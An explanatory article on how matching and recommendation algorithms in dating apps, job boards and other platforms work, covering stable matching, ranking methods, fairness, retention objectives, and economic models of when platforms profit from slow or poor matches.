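# Matching and recommendation algorithms: how they shape who meets, works and trades with whom, and whose interests they serve

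## What are matching algorithms, and where do they now stand between people?

A matching algorithm is a set of steps a computer follows to decide which people, or which people and firms, to bring together. Dating apps use such algorithms to pick the profiles a user sees, job boards to pick vacancies, ride-hailing services to pick a driver, and online shops to pick the sellers at the top of a search. Recommendation algorithms, which rank films, shoes or news stories for one person, work on much the same principles, except that only that person has a choice to make. A matching platform introduces people or firms who must then choose each other, and much of the difficulty of the subject comes from that mutual choice.

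Relatives, friends, colleagues, recruiters and brokers introduced people to each other long before computers. Companies now make a large share of these introductions with software, for millions of people at once.

### Three ways to arrange a match

Matching systems differ in how much choice they leave to participants. In a clearing house, participants only rank the partners they would accept, and a central office computes who is matched with whom. Newly qualified doctors in the United States get their hospital training posts this way, and New York and Boston have used the same method to assign school places.

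The method goes back to a 1962 paper by the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley. Suppose three doctors are looking for posts at three hospitals, each with one place to fill, and their rankings are as follows.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | North | South | West |
| Ben | North | West | South |
| Chloe | South | West | North |
| North hospital | Chloe | Ben | Ana |
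| South hospital | Ana | Chloe | Ben |
| West hospital | Ben | Chloe | Ana |

The doctors apply first. Ana and Ben both apply to North, and Chloe applies to South. North prefers Ben to Ana, so it holds Ben's application and turns Ana away. Ana then applies to South, the next hospital on her list. South has been holding Chloe's application, but it prefers Ana, so it turns Chloe away. Chloe applies to West, which has no one yet, and the procedure ends with Ana at South, Ben at North and Chloe at West. Economists call the method deferred acceptance because no hospital commits itself until the applications run out.

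The result is a stable matching, which means that no two parties would both prefer each other to their current matches. Ana would rather be at North, but North has Ben and prefers him. Chloe would rather be at South, but South has Ana and prefers her. The same reasoning holds for any number of participants. If a doctor prefers another hospital to the one she ended up with, she has already applied there and lost the place to someone the hospital ranks higher, and hospitals only replace a doctor with one they prefer. The procedure must also end, because no doctor applies to the same hospital twice. With three doctors and three hospitals, there can be at most nine applications.

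If Ana went to North, Chloe to South and Ben to West instead, Ana and Chloe would get their first choice and Ben his second. That might seem better for the doctors, but Ben prefers North to West and North prefers Ben to Ana, so only a rule could stop them from making a private deal.

More than one matching can be stable, and some favour one side over the other. If the hospitals make the offers instead, North asks Chloe, South asks Ana and West asks Ben. Each doctor gets one offer and accepts it. This matching is also stable, and every hospital now has its first choice, but Ben drops to his second and Chloe to her last. Gale and Shapley proved that everyone on the side that makes the offers does at least as well as in any other stable matching. Until the late 1990s, the American doctors' programme used a version that favoured hospitals, so even a public and provably sound algorithm can contain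 a decision about whom to favour.

Commercial platforms rarely assign matches as a clearing house does. Most recommend partners and leave the decision to users. *Designing Approximately Optimal Search on Matching Platforms* (Immorlica, Lucier and colleagues, 2021) gives two reasons. A platform can learn a good deal about which types of people get on, but some of what makes a particular pair compatible becomes clear only when they meet. A match also needs both people's consent, which no platform can compel. A clearing house would face practical obstacles as well. It needs everyone's rankings by the same date, but daters and job seekers come and go all year, and nobody can rank fifty thousand strangers.

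A platform that only suggests matches can still influence who pairs up. In a model by Immorlica and colleagues, men and women of various types continually arrive and meet at rates the platform sets. When two people meet, each decides whether to accept the other or wait, at the risk that a life event will take them out of the market first. Letting everyone meet the partners they like best is not always best for users as a whole, partly because of congestion, when many people pursue the same few. Finding the best design is computationally intractable in general, but the paper proposes one that guarantees at least a quarter of the greatest possible total welfare and did substantially better in simulations. It splits the market into separate pools, each with only one type of person on one side. Users would therefore see few kinds of partner and might never learn that others were available.

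Free choice among suggestions does not necessarily lead to a stable matching either. Immorlica and colleagues review earlier theory on people who meet at random and search until they find someone acceptable. Under some assumptions, the outcome approaches a stable matching as search gets easier. But when the mix of people still searching can change, one result guarantees this only if there is exactly one stable matching, and the market of Ana, Ben and Chloe has two.

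Some platforms also set the price. A ride-hailing company typically picks the driver and sets both the fare and the driver's pay, and the passenger and driver can only accept or refuse the offer. The price affects who is matched, since a higher fare leads some passengers to take the bus instead and brings more drivers onto the road.

### What the software aims at, and what it works from

The platform in that model tries to maximise the welfare of its users, but a real company may aim at something else. The objective of an algorithm is the quantity that its operator sets it to maximise or minimise. A car's navigation system will give the same driver one route for the shortest time and another for the least fuel. Similarly, two dating apps with identical members could show them different people if one app is set to maximise replies and the other subscriptions.

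Most worthwhile goals are hard to measure, so engineers use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. A dating app cannot observe whether two people will be happy in five years, but it can count the messages they exchange this week. *Algorithmic Governmentality, Digital Sovereignty, and Agency Affordances*, an article on how platforms steer their users, cites the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt's warning that people easily mistake such data for what the data represent.

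Matching algorithms often use a relationship graph, a record of who is connected to whom and how. Laws and companies usually call it the social graph. A phone's contact list is a small one, listing perhaps a sister, a dentist and a former colleague. A company that holds millions of these lists can work out that two strangers have four friends in common. When Rosenfeld, Thomas and Hausen (2019) surveyed how American couples meet, in *Disintermediating your friends*, the apps Badoo, Hinge and Down all used Facebook's social graph to suggest friends of friends.

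A service has network effects when it becomes more useful to each user as others join. A family stays with a flawed messaging app because all their relatives already use it. Hwang, de Paula and Yang (2026), in *The Rise of Online Dating and Heterogamous Marriages*, describe the same effect in dating. Tinder gives its users few ways to filter profiles, yet they may expect a better chance of finding someone there because so many people use it. In a January 2026 poll of 2,012 American adults by the research firm SSRS (2026), 74 per cent of those aged 18 to 29 who had ever used a dating site or app had used Tinder. A new service with a better algorithm but no members has little to offer, so users who dislike how a large platform treats them may have no equally good alternative.

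### How many people meet, and look for work, this way

The best evidence on couples comes from How Couples Meet and Stay Together, a Stanford University survey that asks a representative sample of Americans to describe in their own words how they met their partners. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that about 39 per cent of heterosexual couples who met in 2017 had met online, up from about 22 per cent in 2009 and none before 1995. Among same-sex couples the share was about 65 per cent. Meeting online overtook meeting through friends around 2013. The survey also records a rise in couples meeting in bars and restaurants after 2010, but the rise consists entirely of couples who found each other online and then went for a drink.

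Newer figures are higher but less reliable. The Cato Institute, an American think tank, cites Stanford research showing that more than 50 per cent of couples who met in 2021 met online, counting forums and social media as well as dating apps. *Singleness and The Pandemic Dating Recession* (Rosenfeld, 2025) explains that the 2022 survey wave went back to 1,722 of the 3,510 adults first surveyed in 2017, and only a small number of them can have started a relationship in 2021. The pandemic was also still keeping people from meeting face to face. "About half" is a fair reading, with a wide margin. A widely shared chart puts the figure at 60 per cent for 2024, and *Turns Out Almost Everyone Will Now Meet Their Spouse Online*, in the magazine Relevant, repeats it, naming only the chart as its source. The Stanford data that Rosenfeld used in 2025 stop in spring 2022, so the 2024 figure needs some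 other basis.

Surveys that ask narrower questions find lower shares. The wedding-planning company The Knot surveyed nearly 17,000 American couples who had married in 2024 or planned to marry in 2025, and roughly 27 per cent had met through a dating site or app, according to Global Dating Insights' *Dating Apps Account for Over a Quarter of U.S. Marriages in 2025*. That figure doesn't count couples who met through social media, and the survey left out couples with no wedding planned. In the SSRS poll, 37 per cent of adults had used a dating site or app at some time, and 6 per cent were using one when polled. Half of those who had ever used one had had a committed relationship with someone they met there, which implies that nearly one American adult in five has had such a relationship.

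The United States is not typical. In 2024, Kowal, Sorokowski and colleagues surveyed 6,646 people in relationships across 50 countries for *Meeting partners online is related to lower relationship satisfaction and love*. Of these, 16 per cent had met their partner online, as had 21 per cent of those whose relationship began in 2010 or later. The respondents came from online survey panels, which miss people who rarely use the internet, so the true share may well be lower.

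Figures for work are patchier. In 2025, 16.8 per cent of people in the EU looked for a job or applied for one online, the highest share on record and up from 11 per cent in 2007, according to Trading Economics' *Individuals using the internet for looking for a job* (2026), which republishes data from the EU's statistical office. In Finland the share was nearly 32 per cent. These are shares of the whole population, most of whom were not looking for work. For figures on job seekers alone, one has to go back to a 2015 survey by the Pew Research Center. It found that 79 per cent of Americans who had looked for work in the previous two years had used online resources in their latest search, according to Speed Matters' *Pew survey*. That figure is old and probably understates present use, and it covers employers' own websites as well as job boards that rank and recommend.

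Online shopping and social networks reach more people than either. In the EU, 74 per cent of people aged 16 to 74 bought something online in 2025, and 67 per cent took part in social networks, according to Eurostat's *Digital economy and society statistics* (2026).

### A layer over social and economic life

Numbers like these are why matching and recommendation systems can be called a layer. People still decide whom to marry, hire or buy from, but they increasingly choose among options that a company's software has shown them. *Algorithmic Governmentality, Digital Sovereignty, and Agency Affordances* borrows a phrase for this from the philosopher Michel Foucault, who described power as structuring "the possible field of action of others". A dating app, for example, lets users decide which way to swipe but determines whose profiles they see. The article does not measure how much this changes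 what people do. Its own study followed 47 master's students as they asked platforms for their data.

Landline telephones made it easier to keep in touch, as Rosenfeld and colleagues point out, but most calls went to people the caller already knew. Online dating has taken over the job of introducing people. Of the couples in the 2017 survey who met online, 89 per cent had been strangers with no personal connection, and only 3.7 per cent had met with the help of a friend or other third person, down from 11.2 per cent in the 2009 survey.

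"Opaque" here means that users cannot see what the system is designed to achieve. *Algorithmic Governmentality, Digital Sovereignty, and Agency Affordances* attributes this to the systems' technical complexity, deliberate company policy, and the large number of firms that handle the data. Even a platform that displays a match score may not act on it. Pettersen and Døving (2023), in *The construction of matches on dating platforms*, studied four services in Norway that ask members long lists of questions and give each possible couple a compatibility score. The services did not list candidates in order of that score. Pettersen and Døving suspect that paying members get an advantage, which is plausible, but the mismatch alone cannot prove it.

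"External" means that someone other than the user sets the rules. When Hwang and colleagues checked the main American dating apps in 2022, Hinge let users filter profiles by race, Tinder did not, and Bumble and Match.com sold the filter to subscribers. The companies decided whether users could act on a racial preference and whether they had to pay to do so.

A system can have either property without the other. An app that lists everyone nearby strictly by distance is external, since the user cannot change the rule, but it is not opaque. Software that a person trains on her own computer to sort her own messages may be opaque to her, yet she sets its aim. In opaque external optimisation, which has both properties, a system that someone else runs chooses a person's options for an objective that the person can neither see nor set.

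Matchmaking was not neutral before algorithms. Families that arranged or approved marriages considered property, religion and reputation, and Rosenfeld and colleagues describe family matchmaking as partly a means of steering the young towards socially acceptable partners. Friends choose which acquaintances to introduce. A recruiter usually works for the employer who pays the fee, and a broker who earns a commission on completed sales has a reason to want the sale completed. People could not always see these motives, but a daughter generally knew what her mother wanted for her and could argue about it, and an applicant who distrusted one recruiter could try another with different clients and prejudices. A large platform applies one company's objective to millions of people, few of whom could say what it is.

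## How does a platform decide whom to show to whom?

A dating app may have fifty thousand members in one city, but a user will look at perhaps thirty profiles in one sitting, so software has to choose which thirty to show. Engineers call this task reciprocal recommendation, because a suggestion succeeds only if both sides accept. Job boards have the same problem with applicants and employers, and social networks use related methods to suggest people to follow.

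### From a swipe to a ranked list

The platform first collects information about each user. Users provide some of it directly, such as their age, location and the gender of the people they hope to meet, and the rest comes from their behaviour. Tinder says it looks at whom a user has liked or rejected, the interests on each profile and visual cues in photos, so someone who has liked several pictures taken at festivals will see more festival-goers. Hinge advises users not to like too many people, because liking everyone reveals nothing about their taste. A hasty skip also counts, since the system may treat it as a sign that the user doesn't want to meet that person or others like them.

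Next the platform filters by distance, age and gender, which removes most members at once. On Hinge, two people can see each other only if each satisfies the other's dealbreakers. Hinge hides anyone who answers "prefer not to say" to the question about children from everyone with a dealbreaker on that subject. Tinder calls regular use the most important part of its algorithm and shows currently active people ahead of the rest. This spares users from writing to members who have stopped looking, but it also rewards users for opening the app.

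The platform then estimates a match probability for each remaining candidate, which is the chance that the candidate and the viewer will accept each other. A common method is to estimate how likely each is to like the other and multiply the two figures. If Maya would like Tom with probability 0.9 but he would like her with probability 0.1, their match probability is 0.09. Sam is a much better suggestion, because she would like him with probability 0.5 and he would like her with probability 0.6, giving 0.30. Tomita and Yokoyama (2026), in *Balancing Fairness and High Match Rates in Reciprocal Recommender Systems*, tested this method in a simulated market with 75 people on one side and 50 on the other. When tastes were purely individual, ranking candidates by the viewer's taste alone produced about 79 expected matches, while ranking them by the product of both tastes produced about 133.

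Most pairs of users have never come across each other, so the software has to predict their interest from the behaviour of similar people. *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness* (Kishimoto, Takehi and colleagues, 2026) does this with records of 1,000 men and 1,000 women from a large Japanese dating platform, who could form a million different couples. It uses a standard technique that gives each user a short list of numbers. The technique adjusts the numbers until combining a man's list with a woman's reproduces the known outcomes, then combines the lists for each remaining pair to predict that pair's outcome. The numbers have no labels, though one might end up tracking something like a taste for the outdoors.

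Ranking comes next, and it matters because people look at the top of a list more than the bottom. Kishimoto and colleagues write the number of matches a viewer can expect from a list of K people as

m = α₁r₁ + α₂r₂ + … + α_K r_K

Here r₁ is the match probability of the person in first place and α₁ is the weight of that place, which reflects how likely the viewer is to look at it. Researchers often set the weights at 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. With match probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, listing the best candidate first gives 0.6 + 0.15 + 0.03 = 0.78 expected matches, while the reverse order gives 0.45. Whatever the exact weights, the best list for the viewer ranks candidates by match probability.

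The platform then uses every like, skip and reply to update its estimates. A profile that rarely appears near the top draws few responses, so the platform learns little about it, and a poor early estimate can last a long time.

### Why the same people keep appearing

Sorting by match probability is best for each viewer considered alone. But when a platform does it for everybody, a person who appeals to most viewers goes to the top of most lists, and gains a further advantage because viewers pay more attention to the top positions.

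Ranking people to produce the most matches can turn a small difference in appeal into a large difference in their chances, as an example adapted from Tomita and Yokoyama shows. A woman gets a list of two men who both want to meet her. If she looks at their profiles, she will certainly accept the first man and will accept the second with probability 0.9. She always looks at the top place but looks at the second place only half the time. Putting the first man on top yields the most matches, with 1 expected match for him and 0.45 for the second man, a total of 1.45. The first man's chances are then more than twice the second man's. Tossing a coin for the top place would give them 0.75 and 0.675, and the total would fall only slightly, to 1.425.

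Concentration also means that matches go to people who have little use for them. On the Japanese platform, Kishimoto and colleagues found that users with few matches were much more likely to be gone the following month. The first few matches made most of the difference, so a tenth match changes little for someone who already has nine.

Some of the attention popular people receive is also wasted. Someone with two hundred unread messages will not answer them all, and an employer with ten interview slots will not interview a hundred applicants. Because of this congestion, showing each viewer the candidates they are most likely to match with does not produce the most matches overall. In the simulated market, when most people wanted the same partners, that approach produced 81 expected matches, while a method that planned all the lists together produced about 90.

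### Sharing out the attention

Fairness-of-exposure ranking tracks how much attention, or exposure, each person has received by adding up the weights of the positions they have held in other people's lists. FairCo, a method Marco Morik and colleagues published in 2020, divides each person's average exposure by their average match probability, which stands in for merit. People with a low ratio get a bonus in the next ranking.

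Suppose a system has made 100 lists with one place each. It gave 80 places to a man with an average match probability of 0.6 and 20 to a woman with 0.3. Dividing each candidate's share of places by their match probability gives 0.8 ÷ 0.6 = 1.33 for him and 0.2 ÷ 0.3 = 0.67 for her. FairCo multiplies the difference between these ratios, 0.67, by the number of lists so far and by a fairness weight that the operator chooses. With a weight of 0.01, she gets a bonus of 0.67, which raises her score from 0.3 to 0.97, above his 0.6, so she takes the next place. Over time, he gets about two places for each one she gets, in proportion to their match probabilities.

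Tomita and Yokoyama use a different standard, envy, which comes from the economics of dividing goods. They say one user envies another if she would expect more matches from the other's places in people's lists than from her own. Their method maximises the product of everyone's expected matches, which economists call Nash social welfare, instead of the sum. If one person has nine matches and another has one, the sum is ten and the product is nine. If they have five and four, the sum drops to nine but the product rises to twenty, so maximising the product favours the more even split.

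The table gives their results for the market of 75 and 50 people. Tastes are purely individual in the first column. In the other two, general popularity makes up 80 per cent of each person's preferences.

| What the ranking maximises | Expected matches, individual tastes | Expected matches, mostly shared tastes | Cases of envy on the larger side, mostly shared tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each viewer's own match probabilities | 132.9 | 81.0 | 2,598 |
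| Total matches across the market | 136.4 | 90.5 | 1,729 |
| The product of everyone's expected matches | 136.0 | 79.6 | 2 |

Fairness reduced the number of matches by almost nothing when people wanted different partners. When they mostly wanted the same ones, removing nearly all the envy reduced matches by 12 per cent. How many matches a real platform would lose therefore depends on how similar its users' tastes are.

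Kishimoto and colleagues object that users do not reward a platform for distributing exposure fairly. One person may be content with two matches a month while another gives up despite getting five, and a rule about exposure does not account for this difference.

### Ranking to keep people on the app

An alternative method, MRet (Matching for Retention), ranks people by how much a match would raise the chance that both parties stay on the platform. Its developers argue that retention is the real goal of most matching companies, since subscriptions depend on it.

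MRet first estimates, for each user, how the chance of staying on the platform rises with the number of matches. When someone opens the app, it scores each candidate by adding the expected gains in that chance for the viewer and the candidate, then sorts by the total. Finding the exact best list would take far too much computation, because the viewer's gain depends on the whole list at once. MRet instead assumes that each extra match helps less than the one before, which lets it score candidates separately. In a trial with 20 users on each side, small enough to compute the exact answer, this shortcut did almost as well.

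Suppose a viewer has two candidates, P, who is popular, and U, who is not. A match with either would raise the viewer's chance of staying on the platform by 0.10. A match would raise P's chance of staying only from 0.95 to 0.96, but would raise U's from 0.50 to 0.80.

| | P | U |
|---|---|---|
| Match probability | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Viewer's gain from a match | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Candidate's gain from a match | 0.01 | 0.30 |
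| Expected total gain | 0.6 × 0.11 = 0.066 | 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.12 |

A ranking that maximises matches puts P first, and a ranking that maximises retention puts U first. (MRet itself reads the gains off each user's curve, treating a 0.3 chance of a match as three-tenths of a match, but the logic is the same.)

The change hurts the viewer, whose chance of a match falls from 0.6 to 0.3. If she were also close to leaving, so that a match would raise her chance of staying by more than 0.28, the same calculation would put P first. A loyal user can therefore get worse suggestions than someone who is about to quit, and has no way of knowing it.

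Kishimoto and colleagues first tested MRet on 2,000 simulated users. It retained more of them than the other methods did, though it produced only about 70 per cent as many matches as match-maximising ranking. Match-maximising ranking retained hardly more users than random lists did. But whether a simulated user stayed depended only on how many matches they got, so the result mainly confirms that MRet works as designed.

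The test on the Japanese platform's data was more realistic. The researchers counted users who had logged in during February 2025 as retained if they logged in again in March. Using 60,000 records, they sorted men and women into five groups each and worked out how retention varied with matches in each group. They then tested the rankings on the 1,000 men and 1,000 women described above. MRet again kept the most users, but match-maximising ranking now came second, well ahead of FairCo and random lists. Matches were so rare in these data that the fairer methods gave much of their exposure to pairs with almost no chance of matching.

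However, MRet was tested only in a simulation, which replayed old records and used the measured link between matches and logins to determine which users stayed. Some of that link may be habit, since heavy users collect more matches and are also likely to log in next month. If so, an extra match would keep fewer people than the curves predict. The simulation could not reveal this error, because MRet learned from the same curves that determined the outcome. A live trial that assigned some users to MRet at random would show whether it keeps more people on the platform.

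MRet also counts both sides of the market equally. Kishimoto and colleagues point out that a company might not. Men are often the paying side of a dating app, so a company might care more about keeping them. It could, for example, double men's gains before adding them to women's.

### Leaving in love, or in disappointment

Suppose a woman on the Japanese platform met someone in February, fell in love and deleted the app. A measure that counts logins would record her as lost, just like a man who gave up after a month without a reply.

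*Price of Anarchy in Algorithmic Matching of Romantic Partners* (Abeliuk, Elbassioni and colleagues, 2019) models this ambiguity mathematically. Each user receives a match worth between 0 and 1. The chance that the user comes back is zero at both ends, because a user with a worthless match gives up on the service and a user with a perfect one has no reason to return. In between, the chance rises and then falls, so a company that cared only about return visits would prefer middling matches to excellent ones.

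In MRet's curves, a match is only a mutual like, and most mutual likes do not lead to a relationship. A user who goes from no matches to three probably becomes more hopeful but stays single. At that stage, the same ranking may both help users and keep them on the platform. The two goals conflict when a platform gets good at predicting which couples will last, because its most successful matches lead users to leave, and a retention measure would count those departures as failures. Marketing researchers call such departures "positive churn". Kishimoto and colleagues cite a 2019 paper on the subject, but their objective does not account for it.

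To tell the two exits apart, a company has to ask people or measure something closer to the outcome. Hinge's We Met feature, described in a student paper published by Harvard, asks two people who matched whether they went on a date and how it went.

Umoh (2026), in *Tinder revolutionized dating, then stopped innovating*, reports that Spencer Rascoff, who became Tinder's chief executive in 2025, asked employees what success looked like. Many stared blankly, and those who answered often named quarterly profit targets. He introduced a measure called Sparks, which is based on conversations in which two matched people go back and forth at least six times. Tinder's study of its users' messages suggested that chats this long led more often to flirting and plans to meet.

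Sparks are a closer measure than logins of what users want, but they can still mislead. According to the *Q1 2026 Prepared Remarks* (2026) of Match Group, which owns Tinder and Hinge, the share of Tinder users who had a Spark was 6 per cent higher in March 2026 than a year before. The number of people having one had fallen by 1 per cent, but monthly active users had fallen by 7 per cent, which is enough to account for the higher share. The share rises when people who aren't having good conversations leave.

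Match Group also says it believes more Sparks will improve retention, which it defines as the share of existing users still active after 30 days. If so, the company has not yet had to choose between increasing Sparks and retaining users. In the second quarter of 2026, Tinder's paying users fell by 5 per cent to 8.5 million, although Umoh reports that matches had risen by 14 per cent over the year. Neither figure measures how many of the users who stopped paying had met someone.

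### When fewer choices help

Ranking limits choice in practice, since few people scroll to the end, but a platform can also leave some options out entirely. Suppose a hundred people are looking for work and each has time for one application. A famous firm has ten vacancies and lesser-known firms have ninety. If every list starts with the famous firm, all hundred people apply there, ninety are rejected and the other firms' ninety vacancies stay empty. If the platform shows the famous firm to only ten people, all hundred can find work, but ninety will never learn that the famous firm was hiring.

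People who are dating are also tempted to wait for someone better, and in the model by Immorlica and colleagues, some end up alone as a result. If the platform stops showing someone the partners most people hold out for, it makes sense for that person to accept a good match. Even when everyone agrees on who is most desirable, the best design may not simply introduce the most desirable people to each other.

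In simulations, the design outperformed random meetings by the most when people's tastes differed or when meeting anyone was difficult. However, the model assumes that two people always value their match equally, so it excludes cases where only one person is interested.

Hinge makes a similar case for limits, although it lets paying subscribers set extra preferences about height, family plans, lifestyle and politics. It says that if everyone could apply unlimited dealbreakers, all users would have fewer potential matches. That may well be true, but it is a reason to limit everyone, including people who pay.

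Restriction can also give some users worse lists for the benefit of others, as happened to the viewer when the ranking put U above P. In *MODE*, Tomita (2026) looks for a way to avoid this. A job seeker's prospects depend both on his own list and on how many stronger candidates the platform has sent to the same employers. The method estimates each person's place in every employer's queue, then gives him the list with the most expected matches, given what everyone else sees. It repeats this for each user in turn, aiming for a set of lists in which nobody would do better with a different one.

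People still end up spread across employers, because even an attractive job is a poor prospect when it has fifty stronger applicants. In every test, on simulated data and on records from a large dating platform, MODE produced more expected matches than the earlier methods. Tomita, who works at the Japanese company CyberAgent, also co-wrote the envy study and the MRet paper, so much of this evidence comes from a connected group of researchers.

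### What Tinder and Hinge say about their methods

For several years Tinder gave each user a hidden desirability score, called Elo after the rating system for chess players. A chess player gains more points by beating a strong opponent than a weak one. Similarly, a like from a highly rated person raised a Tinder user's score more than a like from someone with a low rating, as Engadget's *Tinder ditches its hidden desirability scores* (2019) explains. Tinder then showed people others with similar scores. The score offended users who heard about it, but it also limited crowding, because the most popular members did not appear in everyone's list.

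Tinder announced in 2019 that it no longer relied on the Elo score, which it now calls "old news". Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Tinder scraps desirability scores* doubted that the replacement was very different, since it adjusted a person's potential matches after every swipe on their profile. Tinder's current explanation partly supports that doubt. The company says the selection still depends on how often other people like or reject a profile, even if it no longer reduces those responses to a single number.

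Tinder says its algorithm doesn't track religion, ethnicity or social status. But it suggests people whose photos resemble ones a user has liked before. Depending on which visual cues the software detects, this matching could reproduce a user's preference for one ethnic group without any record of ethnicity.

Hinge has publicly explained its matching mainly in terms of the Gale-Shapley algorithm. In 2018 it introduced Most Compatible, a daily suggestion that combines the algorithm with machine learning, according to 9to5Mac's *Match-owned Hinge dating app uses ‘stable marriage’ AI algorithm for its matches* (2018). A spokesperson told Fortune (2024) that the system uses people's past likes to work out whom they would prefer. Hinge's founder, Justin McLeod, denied that the app had an "attractiveness score".

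Gale and Shapley's procedure, which Hinge still advertises as a "Nobel-Prize-winning algorithm", guarantees a stable result when participants supply their true rankings and accept the outcome. Hinge estimates the rankings, and its users can ignore its suggestions, so it can't guarantee the same result. The procedure is still useful because, if Hinge pairs people one to one, it cannot recommend the same popular person to a thousand others on the same day.

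In early tests, Hinge found that users were eight times as likely to go on dates with matches from Most Compatible as with those from its other recommendations, according to the Harvard student paper. The company inferred the dates from exchanges of phone numbers. The figure also cannot show how much Gale and Shapley's method contributed, since any feature that picks a user's single most promising candidate ought to beat the average suggestion.

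Hinge replaced its recommendation system in 2025 with one that uses deep learning, a form of machine learning that finds patterns in large amounts of data. Hinge says the new system predicts both whom a user will like and who will like them back. It doesn't mention Gale and Shapley in its explanation. Hinge says in its *AI Principles* that users should be able to understand easily how it uses AI, and it does tell them which information the system uses and how to influence their suggestions.

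Neither company publishes the weight it gives each signal or the exact quantity its ranking maximises. Hinge says it wants to get people out on promising dates rather than keep them on the app, which would make its objective quite different from MRet's, but its users cannot verify this. Someone who finds U at the top of her list cannot tell whether the software ranked U first because it predicted that she would like U or that U would cancel a subscription.

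## When does a platform profit from matching people slowly or badly?

A dating app loses two customers when it makes a lasting match, as Planet Money's *The dating app paradox*, a newsletter article from the American broadcaster NPR, points out. In economists' mathematical models, whether such a company gains from poor matches depends mainly on how it can charge.

### A market with two kinds of people

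*(Mis-)Matchmaker* (Gieselmann, 2025) models a platform with no competitors. In each round, a user pays a fee or watches adverts, and the platform introduces them to one person. Each sees how desirable the other is and decides whether to accept. If both accept, they leave the platform together. If not, each can go through another round. The platform knows everyone's desirability and chooses who meets whom, and users correctly anticipate their chances.

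Suppose equal numbers of two types of people arrive, higher types with a desirability of 2 and lower types with a desirability of 1. Each member of a couple gets the product of the two numbers, so a match is worth 4 to each person if both are higher types, 2 if the couple is mixed and 1 if both are lower types. Staying single is worth nothing. For simplicity, nobody minds waiting or finds a partner elsewhere, and the platform can charge at most 0.5 a round.

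If the platform introduces everyone to someone of their own type, they all accept at once and pay 0.5 each. The higher type's net gain is 3.5 and the lower type's is 0.5.

Now suppose half of the introductions are mismatches. Higher types turn down lower ones because they can expect to do better by waiting. They have a one-in-two chance of meeting another higher type in each round, so on average they search for two rounds, pay 1 in total and come out 3 ahead. Lower types also need two rounds on average, since the higher types they meet reject them. They pay 1 for a match worth 1, so they gain nothing and are only just willing to search. Everyone ends up with the same kind of partner as before, but they wait twice as long and the platform earns twice as much.

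Random introductions would give the same result in this market, so a platform needs no data to be this slow, but with data it can match people even worse. According to Gieselmann's equations, the most profitable rule here introduces higher types to each other in only a quarter of their rounds. At that rate, higher types do as well by settling for a lower type as by holding out for each other, and some of them settle.

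| | Everyone meets their own type | Half of introductions are mismatches | Most profitable rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rounds of search | 1 | 2 | 2.67 |
| Average payment per user | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Higher type's gain after fees | 3.50 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| Lower type's gain after fees | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of users who end up in mixed couples | None | None | One third |

Mixed couples lower the total in this model because it multiplies the two partners' values. A higher couple and a lower couple get 10 between them, while two mixed couples get 8. The model may describe some jobs fairly well, since a skilled worker achieves more at a productive firm. It describes love more crudely, because it assumes that everyone agrees on who is desirable. Gieselmann also points out that mixed couples can benefit society, because marriage between people of similar standing adds to inequality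 between households.

### Why not charge more for a quick match?

If the platform in this example could charge any fee, it would charge higher types 4 and lower types 1, and introduce everyone to someone of their own type in the first round. It would earn an average of 2.5 per user, nearly twice as much as under the most profitable slow rule, but its fees would take everything users gained from their matches. Delay is therefore profitable only as a substitute for a price the platform cannot charge, or when something else makes long searches profitable. Gieselmann examines limited fees, advertising and overconfident users.

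Platforms often face limits on the fees they can charge. Apple's app store caps a single in-app purchase at $999.99, while some traditional matchmakers charge more than ten times that, and many people hesitate to spend a large sum online at once. A platform may also have to charge all its users the same fee. In the two-type model, a platform with this constraint never introduces everyone to their own type, unless it is more profitable to stop serving the lower type altogether.

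Charging people different prices can also bring legal trouble. From March 2015, Tinder charged Californians aged about 30 and over more than younger users for its premium services. In January 2026, a judge gave preliminary approval to a $60.5 million settlement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tinder $60.5 Million Age Bias Class Action Deal Gets Early Nod* (2026). A company that set its fees by desirability instead of age would also have reason to expect lawsuits.

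A platform that sells advertising has an incentive to delay matches, because showing a user twice as many adverts in one sitting does not bring in twice as much money. Suppose income equals the square root of the annoyance the adverts cause. A platform that causes 1 unit of annoyance in a single round of search earns 1. If it spreads the same annoyance over four rounds, at 0.25 each, it earns 0.5 a round and 2 in total. The incentive is weaker if users are likely to meet someone offline in the meantime, since the platform then loses them before it has shown all its adverts.

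Overconfidence can make delay profitable even when the platform is free to set its fees. Lower types who believe they are higher types reject other lower types, and higher types reject them, so they keep paying until they give up. Suppose users have a 5 per cent chance of leaving in each round for some other reason. To keep people searching, the platform cuts the higher type's fee from 4 to about 1.9. An overconfident user pays this fee for 19 rounds on average, or about 36 in all, without finding a partner. With the two types above in equal numbers, the strategy is profitable once roughly 6 per cent of lower types overrate themselves in this way.

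Gieselmann cites research showing that unemployed people overestimate how quickly they will find work and adjust their expectations too little as the months pass. In the model, overconfident users don't adjust their expectations at all after being rejected. If real users lowered their hopes after a few rounds, the platform would earn much less from them.

### A platform that profits from good matches

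Wittbrodt (2026), in *Optimal Platforms for Search and Matching*, also studies a monopoly platform that maximizes revenue, but this one matches people efficiently. The platform does not know which users are more productive, so it lets them choose from search options at different prices, such as a premium plan for meeting highly productive partners and a cheaper basic plan. Couples eventually separate and search again.

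The platform needs to keep higher types from buying the basic plan. Sellers often deal with this problem by making the cheap version worse, as airlines do with cramped seats. But adding mismatches to the basic plan would make it more tempting to higher types. Every meeting involves two people, so the platform can add these mismatches only by putting some higher types in the plan, which makes other higher types want to join it. The platform then has to lower its premium price to keep them. Mismatches also reduce the total value of the matches, and so the amount users will pay. Since both effects cost the platform money, it introduces everyone on the platform to their own type.

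In Wittbrodt's model, even a company that charges only during the search does not prolong it, because it can set the fee as high as users will pay, and they will pay more for a search that ends well.

The two models conflict less than they seem to. Like Wittbrodt's platform, Gieselmann's matches everyone efficiently when it can charge each type whatever it likes. Their conclusions differ because Wittbrodt assumes freely chosen fees, no income from adverts and users who judge themselves correctly, which removes all three of Gieselmann's reasons for delay. Gieselmann's platform also knows people's types while Wittbrodt's does not, but this doesn't explain the different conclusions.

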